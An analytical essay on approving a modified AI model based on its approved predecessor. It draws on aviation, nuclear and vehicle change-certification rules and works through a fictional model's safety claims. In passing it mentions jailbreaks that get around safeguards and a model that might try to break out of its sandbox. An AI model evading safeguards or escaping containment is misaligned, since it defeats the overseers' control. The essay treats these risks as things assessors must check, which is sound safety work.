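# Certifying a Modified AI Model Against an Approved Predecessor: Precedents from Aviation, Nuclear Power and Road Vehicles

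## What it means to approve a change instead of a whole system

Change-based certification means approving a modified system by examining the modification and relying on an earlier approval for everything else. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, railways and car manufacturers all work this way to some degree. A regulator or an independent assessor first approves one version after a full assessment. When the manufacturer later changes the system, it describes the change, works out what the change could affect, repeats the checks on those parts and reuses the earlier evidence for the rest.

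AI developers often build a new model by modifying an older one, so they may also want to assess one model thoroughly and then approve its successors based on what changed. Engineers developed this shortcut for machines with separable parts, and its assumptions may not hold for a neural network.

### Why industries certify changes

The motive for approving only the change is mostly cost. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007), written for a consortium of avionics companies, reported that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of re-certification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. The consortium wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change. High costs also delay changes. Owners save up modifications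 and certify them in batches, so a fix for a known fault can wait for unrelated upgrades.

When a changed system is approved again from scratch, much of the repeated work adds very little assurance. Suppose a firm replaces the memory chips in an aircraft's mission computer because the old ones are no longer made. The navigation software hasn't changed, so redoing the mathematical proof that it computes the right heading would only produce the same proof. Somebody still has to check that the new chips behave like the old ones in the ways the software depends on.

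In 2007, Fenn and colleagues still described certifying changes cheaply as an ambition and their own process for doing so as immature. Avionics engineers found the method hard even on systems they had designed part by part, which matters when aviation is cited as a precedent for approving an AI model based on its differences from an approved predecessor.

### Safety cases, baselines and deltas

In many of these industries, assessors base their decision on a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", intended to justify calling a system acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries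 adopted them later, after disasters of their own.

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, the argument that connects the two, and context. Context is easy to overlook. In their example, the safety argument assumes that British train drivers act on a buzzer that warns them of a signal passed at danger. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and then the safety case is wrong even though nobody has altered the train. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds.

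The approved baseline is the exact version of a system that the assessor accepted, together with the evidence for it. NASA uses "baseline" similarly, for an agreed description of an item at a point in time, against which engineers can compare later changes. The delta is the full set of differences between the approved baseline and the modified system. It has to include changes in users, tools and operating conditions as well as parts, as the train buzzer example illustrates.

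EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, distinguishes a unit safety case, which covers an ongoing service, from a project safety case, which covers a change. According to SKYbrary's *Safety Case* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, a project safety case normally considers only the risks that the change creates or modifies. It either assumes that the situation before the change was at least tolerably safe or relies on the unit safety case to show this.

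### What changes when a neural network changes

A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody chooses them by hand. Paterson and colleagues describe training as adjusting the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

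*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) separates pretraining, which learns the weights from scratch on a large dataset, from fine-tuning, which adapts an existing checkpoint using a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning can update all the weights, or it can freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter's behaviour is defined only on the exact checkpoint its developers trained it against. The baseline for a neural network therefore has to be a particular set of files, because a product name is not enough to identify it.

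In conventional avionics, engineers can justify every line of code by the requirement it implements, but *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) observes that learned weights have no such link to requirements. This makes the size of a change hard to interpret. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) includes a weight-by-weight comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. The total shift was only about 0.44% of the overall magnitude of the weights, yet in the layers sampled only 6 or 7% of the weights kept exactly the same value. In the head, the final part of the network, only 2% did, while the embeddings, which turn input text into numbers, were mostly untouched, at 81%. Altering 93% of the lines in a flight-control program would not be a small change, but the share of weights altered in a network is little guide to the size of the change, because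 hardly any single weight has a function that anyone can name.

A small total change in a model's weights also gives little assurance that its performance is unchanged. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports scores for several checkpoints from one fine-tuning run on 67 computer tasks. The model solved 46 tasks when the weights had moved by about 2.2 parts in 100,000 and an average of 52.5 at 3.1 parts in 100,000. Performance began to fall with larger updates. The first score comes from a single evaluation run and the second from four, so part of the gap may be noise, but changes this small do seem able to affect performance.

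### An invented example: models A and B

Model A is a fictional language model that can use software tools. An assessor has approved it on four claims:

- C1: A cannot give substantial help with a specified dangerous task.
- C2: A's rate of harmful compliance, meaning how often it answers a harmful request instead of refusing, is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.
- C3: An output filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers that get through.
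- C4: A sandbox, a sealed computing environment, keeps A's tools off the outside network.

Suppose the testers checked C2 with harmful requests drawn at random from the kind that A will receive in use. If the true rate of harmful answers were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests would be 0.997ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 998. About a thousand requests without a harmful answer would therefore support C2. If C2 and C3 both hold, at most 0.3% of harmful requests succeed and the filter misses 5% of those answers, so at most 15 harmful requests in 100,000 end with a harmful answer reaching the user.

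C3 could become outdated even if A doesn't change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as an ongoing process for this sort of reason, since people discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and threats change.

The developer then makes model B by fine-tuning A on 20,000 customer-support dialogues and serving the result with 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. This saves memory but stores each weight less precisely, with 256 possible values instead of 65,536. The filter and the sandbox stay the same. These changes could weaken A's safety even though nobody intended them to. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats fine-tuning that erodes the original model's safety as a supply-chain risk. It concerns organisations that, much like B's developer, may release a fine-tuned model without repeating the original safety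 training.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the case for approving B on the strength of A has four premises:

1. The old system was acceptable.
2. The delta is fully known.
3. The delta can affect only certain claims.
4. The assessor has checked those claims again, on the new system, and they hold.

Therefore the new system is acceptable.

Let *S* be the set of claims behind the approval, here C1 to C4, and let *I* be the subset that the delta can affect. Write *c*(A) for "claim *c* is true of A". The first premise gives *c*(A) for every claim in *S*. The third says that for every claim outside *I*, *c*(A) implies *c*(B). The fourth gives *c*(B) for every claim inside *I*. So *c*(B) holds for every claim in *S*. Knowing the delta supports the argument indirectly, because nobody can put limits on the effects of a difference they have not noticed.

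The step from "all the old claims are true of B" to "B is acceptable" also assumes that the old claims are still enough. If the company also lets B issue refunds, B could issue refunds it shouldn't while all four claims remain true. A new regulation can require more claims too. Kelly and McDermid mention a regulation on accidental deployment of thrust reversers, which followed the loss of a Lauda Air flight. A safety case that met every earlier requirement would still have been incomplete under the new rule.

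This approach saves work only when *I* is small. If *I* grows until it equals *S*, the argument is still valid, but the assessor has to do a full assessment. The dangerous error is making *I* too small, because an untested claim is then treated as tested.

For B, the premise that the delta is known looks unusually strong, at least for the weights. Subtracting one file of weights from the other gives every numerical difference, and most engineers don't have such a complete list for a modified aircraft. But no one can tell from this list which of C1 to C4 is in *I*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributes the general difficulty to opaque inner workings and open-ended uses, which make it hard to predict whether and how such a system will cause harm.

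### "Unaffected" and "no worse"

An argument of this form can support two different kinds of claim about the new version, and they need different evidence.

"This property is unaffected" is a claim about causes. It needs a reason why the delta cannot reach the property, and given that reason the old test results stand without new measurements. C4 is the natural candidate. The sandbox is ordinary software that fine-tuning does not edit, and if it blocks every outgoing connection whatever the program inside attempts, then the tests the assessor accepted for A apply to B too. But "whatever the program inside attempts" has to be true. If the sandbox passed its tests only because A never tried very hard to get out, the claim depended on A's behaviour all along. (Modular safety cases are a way of writing such dependencies down.)

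Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give an example of this reasoning. A new diagnostic tool is argued to be safe by analogy with one that hospitals have used safely for two years, because the two have the same architecture and data checks and differ only in their interface. They warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. The argument seems weak even when only the interface differs, because a new interface can change what doctors enter and how they read the answer, and both were part of the context in which the old tool was safe.

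An assessor can use measurements to show that a new version is no worse than the old one, without understanding the mechanism. This requires a test that captures the property, results for both versions under the same conditions, and a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening the assessor will accept as "no worse". The assessor must set the margin before testing, and the statistical comparison must then rule out any larger worsening. C2 suits this approach because an assessor can send A and B the same harmful requests and compare how often each complies. The conclusion applies only to the kinds of requests tested.

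It also falls short of C2 itself. Suppose A's true rate is 0.25% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points. B's true rate could be 0.32%, which would count as no worse than A but still break the 0.3% limit. If the original approval set an absolute limit, somebody also has to check B against it.

In Lee and colleagues' template for updates, the top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". One supporting claim is that safety benchmarks show no statistically significant degradation from the prior version. On its own, this is weaker than showing that the system is no worse, because a small enough test will almost never find significant degradation, even when the system has become worse. They do use a margin elsewhere in the paper.

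A European regulation that has applied to air navigation providers since January 2020 includes a comparative standard, "as safe as before". STAC, the technical service of the French civil aviation authority, has published guidance on the concept. The draft guidance in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Commission Regulation (EU) XXXX/XXX*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists "as safe as it was before" as one of three possible objectives for a change. The other two accept a less safe system. In one, the authority agrees that some benefit to society compensates for the reduced safety. In the other, further changes will make the system safe enough, and the authority accepts the extra risk in the meantime.

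### Errors in the original approval

Both kinds of claim inherit any errors in the first approval. Suppose A could help with the dangerous task, but its testers failed to draw that ability out. Then C1 was false when the assessor accepted it. An argument that fine-tuning left C1 unaffected extends the false claim to B, and a test showing that B helps no more than A shows only that B is about as dangerous as A. The assessor will find the mistake only if they check C1 again, and do so with a better check than the first.

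A change-based safety case starts by assuming that the approved predecessor is safe. That is defensible when a sound assessment supports it, but such assumptions have been wrong even for ordinary machines. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, after contractors had prepared a safety case for the type in 2004–05. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss, said that the exercise produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it manifestly was not, and that it missed obvious risks. He listed "prior assumptions of safety" among its faults. Habli and colleagues also note that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating.

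Sometimes the original system was never assessed. Lee and colleagues apply their method to government tenders, where an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers. Across 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%, so the new arrangement counted as no worse. There were no correct scores to check either arrangement against. Human reviewers who shared a bias would agree with each other, and an AI model with the same bias would agree with them too.

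## Recording what was approved and what has changed

An assessor can list the differences between A and B only if somebody recorded exactly what A was. For an aircraft computer, keeping this record is routine work with part numbers, version numbers and an archive. It is still easy to leave something out, usually something nobody thought of as part of the system.

### Reused software in aviation

Developers of airborne software can follow DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way of meeting its rules. Section 12.1 covers software from earlier projects. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for its engineers, shows separate headings for modifying the software, installing it in a different aircraft, and changing its application or development environment.

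The environment includes tools and hardware. A developer who switches to another code generator, or runs the same one with different options, has to analyse the effect because the resulting code may differ. If the processor changes, the developer has to identify which components need modifying and which of the earlier integration tests to repeat. According to the guide, developers should always expect to run at least a minimal set of these tests.

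Another heading covers upgrades to the development baseline. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Software that met the requirements for a minor role may later be used in a more critical one, where the old evidence is too weak even if the code has not changed.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out the order of checks for reusing previously approved software. The applicant first reviews the software's service history and plans how to resolve any safety problems, then checks that the software level is high enough for the new role. If both are satisfactory and the software needs no modification, the original approval can serve as the basis for approving it in the new installation. If the level is too low, the applicant has to upgrade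 the development baseline. If the software needs modification, the applicant does a change impact analysis to determine what to verify again.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Unmodified software can still fail in a new installation. Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

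Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it because its launch preparation was different, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

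The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold a value no higher than 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the value went over the limit. The code had no protection against this, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit, running the same code, shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

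The engineers had looked for this kind of error, found seven variables that could overflow, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no reference to this justification in the source code. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

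Ariane 4's good record probably made this easier to miss. Furniss, reporting on the inquiry for FlightGlobal, put it at 57 successful launches. Engineers used simulated units in the full-system simulations, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. The Board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the failure.

In DO-178C's terms, this was a change of installation. Comparing the old code with the new would have found almost no differences, because the important change was in the trajectory. The Board recommended that engineers identify the code's implicit assumptions, make restrictions on its use explicit, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. A change in operating conditions will appear in the delta only if the baseline recorded those conditions.

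### Identification numbers for vehicle software

Carmakers can change a car's software after they have sold it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for such updates. As itemis' *UNECE R156* explains, a manufacturer needs an audited software update management system before it can get type approval, the official acceptance of a vehicle design. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must keep track of the software version in use and be able to show whether an update affects the approval.

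The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN for this. The manufacturer assigns one to the software relevant to a particular approval, and an inspector can read it from the vehicle. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of steering software, whose identifier would begin with "RX79" because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, followed by a number for the software version. Each version in each vehicle type should have its own RXSWIN. The manufacturer also has to be able to restore the previous state if an update fails, so it has to keep the old version.

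Each RXSWIN belongs to one regulation, so an update to the entertainment system need not change the steering number. An AI developer could copy this by giving model A one identifier for each safety claim. The identifier for C4 would cover the sandbox, the tools and their permissions, and the identifier for C2 would cover the weights and nearly everything else that shapes an answer. But somebody has to decide what each identifier covers. If they leave out a component that affects the claim, the identifier will stay the same when that component changes, and people will take this to mean that the evidence still applies.

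### What identifies an AI model

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) define a trained network by its architecture and the values of its learned numbers (weights and biases). They argue that developers can meet DO-178C's configuration management objectives for machine learning at any assurance level. This seems right, since a file of weights is as easy to label and store as any other file.

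Verifying what the file does is much harder. DO-178C has a category for data files, such as configuration tables, that influence software without altering its executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues reject using this category for weights, although weights seem to fit the description, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they consider impossible for a large network.

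A language model that people use over the internet also has many more parts than a network that labels camera images. For model A, the baseline would have to include at least these:

| Item | What to record | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, including adapters | Fine-tuning |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model processes | Vocabulary, version and the format for conversations | A harmful request reaches the model as different tokens from those in the tests |
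| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Full text | Somebody deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests |
| Sampling settings, which control how the system picks each token | Temperature (the amount of randomness), cut-offs and length limits | A higher temperature makes rare answers more common |
| Inference code and hardware, which run the model | Versions of the server software and compiler, server configuration, type of chip | A new compiler handles one operation differently |
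| Numerical precision | Number formats for the weights and for intermediate results | 8-bit weights replace 16-bit ones |
| Filters | Version and threshold | A looser threshold lets more harmful answers through, which affects C3 |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, its accounts and its network access | A new browser tool gets access to the outside network, which affects C4 |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Because of the Ariane failure, the table should also record the expected use: who sends the requests, in which languages and for what purpose.

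The developer also has to keep the weights, because a record of how they were trained is not enough. Under DO-178C, a developer must be able to regenerate the executable program from archived source code. A 2003 FAA order also required the tools that generate the final executable to always produce exactly the same output from the same input. But two runs of neural network training on the same data will generally end with different weights unless the developer controls every source of randomness and the order of the parallel calculations.

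The order of calculations matters because computers round. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are spaced two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 after rounding, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes several levels at which one can specify a network. The loosest specifies only the mathematics. The next also fixes the number formats, then comes the order of every elementary operation, and the strictest also fixes how the hardware and compiler carry out those operations, including the rounding.

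Valot and colleagues allow the deployed version of a network to differ from the trained one. If the rules permit a maximum error *R* and the trained network's largest error on the test data is *e*, the deployed version's error on those data stays within *R* as long as its output never differs from the trained network's by more than *R* − *e*. With a limit of 5 metres and a largest error of 3 metres, the deployed version may differ by up to 2 metres. They derive similar margins for other measures of error.

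This works well for a network that estimates a distance, but it is harder to apply to a language model. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The answers may then diverge completely, so the assessor has to compare how often each version behaves badly instead of how far apart their outputs are.

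### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a postmortem of three faults that had made the models' answers worse. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as attributing the problems users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone". The faults were in the systems that run the models, so hashing the weights would not have revealed them.

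The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, this initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A load-balancing change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Google's Vertex AI platform it was less than 0.0004%. The postmortem also describes the routing as "sticky", meaning that a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for the next one. Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September.

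On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors appeared in code. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

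The remaining fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A code change triggered a latent bug in the TPU compiler, which then mishandled the step that picks the most probable next tokens. As in the Ariane case, a flaw in an existing component did no visible harm until something around it changed. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Opus 3 among the affected models.

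InfoQ also quotes Anthropic as saying that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic was serving Claude on hardware from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, so an evaluation on one might have missed a fault on another.

Stray Thai characters are mostly a nuisance, but a serving fault could also undermine a safety claim. Suppose model A complies with 0.2% of harmful requests on correctly configured servers and 3% on misconfigured ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the misconfigured servers, the overall rate is about 0.22%, and C2 still holds. If 16% do, the overall rate is about 0.65%, more than twice the limit. Testers who used only the correctly configured servers would still measure 0.2%.

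An identifier like the RXSWIN would have helped with the routing fault if it had covered the server configuration and the system had attached it to every answer. Engineers could then have seen that some answers came from the wrong configuration. It would have helped less with the compiler bug, because a new version number would have shown only that the code had changed, which happens all the time, and not that this change was harmful.

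### The change record for B

B's developer compares each item in the table with the baseline for A and finds two differences to record:

1. **Weights.** The entry for the fine-tuning gives the hashes of the old and new weights, the version of the customer-support dataset, and the training code and settings.
2. **Numerical precision.** The entry for the move to 8-bit weights gives the conversion method and the code and chips that run the converted model.

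The record should include the dataset because the numerical difference between the two sets of weights is hard to interpret. Someone who reads the dialogues may notice, for instance, that the support agents never refuse a customer, which is a reason to worry about C2.

"8-bit" alone would also be too vague. Valot and colleagues note that an 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so adding 1 to 127 causes an overflow, and the specification has to define what happens then. If the 8-bit version needs different inference code, the entry should include that too.

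The developer should keep the fine-tuned model from before the conversion to 8 bits. If B complies with more harmful requests than A, testers can run this intermediate version to find out which change is responsible. The two changes may also interact. Suppose the 8-bit values are spaced 0.008 apart and fine-tuning raised a group of weights by 0.001 each. After rounding, about seven in eight of those weights would be the same as without fine-tuning, and the rest would be 0.008 higher.

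The record has only two entries because B will serve the same users as A, with the same system prompt, tools and permissions. If the company later puts B on a public help desk where customers write in languages the testers never tried, it has to add a third entry, even if every file stays the same.

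## Deciding whether a change needs a new approval

B's developer has a record with two entries, and somebody has to decide whether either should go back to the assessor. Sending every change back would lose most of the savings expected from change-based approval. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars therefore have rules for sorting changes, and in all three industries the manufacturer or operator does the first sorting.

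### Minor, major and significant changes to aircraft

US aviation regulations classify changes to an approved aircraft design as minor or major. Section 21.93, in *Changes to Type Certificates* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The FAA expects the company that holds the type certificate (the design approval) to classify its own changes. Certain applicants may also approve minor changes before sending the FAA any data.

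The company then has to know which edition of the safety rules its change must meet. Safety rules get stricter over time, and an old design may not satisfy the current ones. The changed product rule, section 21.101, starts from a strict default. According to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements in force on the date of the application. But the applicant may use older requirements in these cases:

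- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer requirement would add little to safety or would be impractical.

Some small aircraft have an exception of their own.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Ariane 5 would have counted as a significant change because its guidance software was designed for Ariane 4's trajectory, an assumption that no longer held.

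The FAA also has to consider a change together with relevant earlier changes. Its guidance on the rule, *AC 21 101 1B* (2022), has a section on the cumulative effects of successive changes, a problem now closely associated with the Boeing 737 MAX. Some changes go beyond "significant" and require a new certificate. Under section 21.19 (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*), the company has to apply for one if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

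### The eight questions for nuclear plants

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule whose present form dates from 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets nuclear plant operators make some changes without its prior approval. The baseline for judging a change is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the analyses showing that its safety equipment will work. The report counts as including any changes made since its last update, so each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

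An operator can go ahead only if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and the answer to all eight of the following questions is no. They paraphrase the list in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. Would the change:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident covered by the report happens?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in how likely safety equipment is to malfunction in a way the report covers?
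3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident the report covers?
4. do the same for the consequences of a malfunction the report covers?
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report?
6. make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
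8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses?

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before making the change. If all the answers are no, the operator still has to write down why, send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. This lets the NRC catch misclassified changes, although possibly after they have been made.

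The question about methods is there because a new way of calculating a temperature can hide a worse result, even though it does not make the reactor any hotter. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* recounts that in 1997 NRC staff took the view that an operator could not settle whether a change made the result worse by comparing results from two different methods, and had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. The same applies to AI models. If A complied with 0.2% of harmful requests on last year's test and B complies with 0.2% on this year's, B could still be worse, because this year's test may be easier.

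### Digital upgrades

Many plants have been replacing analogue instruments with digital ones, partly because they can no longer get spare parts. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote guidance on applying 50.59 to these upgrades, and the NRC's *RG 1.187, Rev. 3* covers it. The main new worry is software common cause failure, in which the same fault disables several redundant devices at once, as happened when both of Ariane 5's inertial units shut down.

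The NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) begins with a screening step. If the change has no adverse effect on a safety-related function described in the plant's safety analysis report, the operator doesn't need to go through the eight questions. Introducing software is not automatically adverse, but most digital changes to redundant safety systems are. A simple device, such as a digital transmitter that reads one signal and sends out one value, can pass the screening, especially if engineers can test it comprehensively and it has a long operating history. Replacing one digital device with another does not pass automatically, since the new one may respond at a different speed or fail differently.

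When a change does reach the eight questions, the operator can use engineering judgement to argue that the likelihood of a common software failure is "sufficiently low". This means the failure is much less likely than those the safety report considers, and about as likely as the common causes the report leaves out, such as design flaws and calibration errors. The operator bases the argument on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For instance, thorough testing can compensate for a lack of operating experience if an analysis also accounts for untested states.

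NEI does not allow this kind of judgement for replacing the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency safety equipment. If model A's refusals are the main protection against a dangerous use, they seem closer to a shutdown system than to a transmitter. A's developer would then have a weak case for relying on judgement when it changes them. The developer would also find it very difficult to account for untested states, because the possible inputs to a language model are practically unlimited.

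### The proposal to loosen 50.59

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to the rule, which currently gives no number for "minimal". One would let operators use numerical risk estimates to answer the questions about accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. An operator could calculate how much a change adds to the expected frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. The operator would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has already accepted for another application, and would still have to maintain safety margins and layers of defence.

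The other change would let operators adopt new evaluation methods without prior approval if they follow an approved programme for checking models and quantifying their uncertainty. The NRC would review how operators establish that a method is credible, instead of reviewing each new method. The argument for this change is that the present rule discourages operators from using better analytical tools. The same complaint seems reasonable for AI, because testers keep finding better ways to elicit dangerous behaviour and a rule that penalised new tests would do harm. A developer who adopts a better test can avoid the problem by running it on both A and B.

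Comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped that the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In late October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major reactor rule under the same executive order. This was a separate rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors, so the eight questions still applied then.

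### When a car needs an extension

For cars, the EU's vehicle approval regulation (2018/858) distinguishes a revision of a type approval from an extension. The authority issues a revision if the vehicle still complies and needs no new inspections or tests. It issues an extension if the vehicle needs further inspections or tests, if information on the certificate itself changes, or if new requirements have started to apply.

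A manufacturer whose software update affects an approved system must go to the approval authority. If the result is an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer must also update the RXSWIN. The result depends mostly on whether the old test results are still sufficient. This is a fairly direct version of the argument for approving a modified AI model based on its approved predecessor.

### Modification in AI law

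Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, if it undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

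The Act's recital 128 uses broader language, referring to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The difference matters for neural networks because almost any fine-tuning may affect compliance, but finding out whether it did requires testing. The question is mostly theoretical for now, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

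This definition does not fit general-purpose models well, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, point out, because such models have no single intended purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that treat these models separately. They use different rules depending on who makes the change:

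- **Another company modifies the model.** It becomes the provider of a general-purpose model itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The fixed threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original is in the Act's most tightly regulated class, models with systemic risk, and 10²³ otherwise.
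- **The original provider keeps training the model.** Everything it does after the start of the main pretraining run belongs to the lifecycle of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

The original provider could therefore spend more on later training than on pretraining, and the result would still legally be the same model. But the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life and, for a model with systemic risk, include assessing those risks. The outside company's duties cover only its modification. A separate code of practice lets providers argue that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted.

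California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification qualifies. The developer therefore sets its own threshold, although outsiders can read it and complain if it is too lax. SB 53 is also milder than the aviation and nuclear rules because a substantial modification requires only a published report, not approval of the model.

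### Measuring how different a modified model is

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Pacchiardi and colleagues asked when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. They approached the question by measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

They prefer to compare capability profiles. Testers estimate how difficult a task each model can handle in four broad cognitive domains, which gives four numbers per model. If the original has levels *a*₁ to *a*₄ and the modified model has levels *b*₁ to *b*₄, the L1 distance between them is

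|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|.

They chose L1 because the distances of successive changes add up to the total distance from the starting model, as long as no later change reverses an earlier one. Suppose a model starts at level 3 in every domain. One round of fine-tuning raises the first domain to 4, and another raises the second domain to 4. Each round has a distance of 1, and the total L1 distance is 2. The total straight-line distance (L2) is only about 1.41. L∞ counts only the largest single difference, so its total is 1, and the second round appears to have changed nothing.

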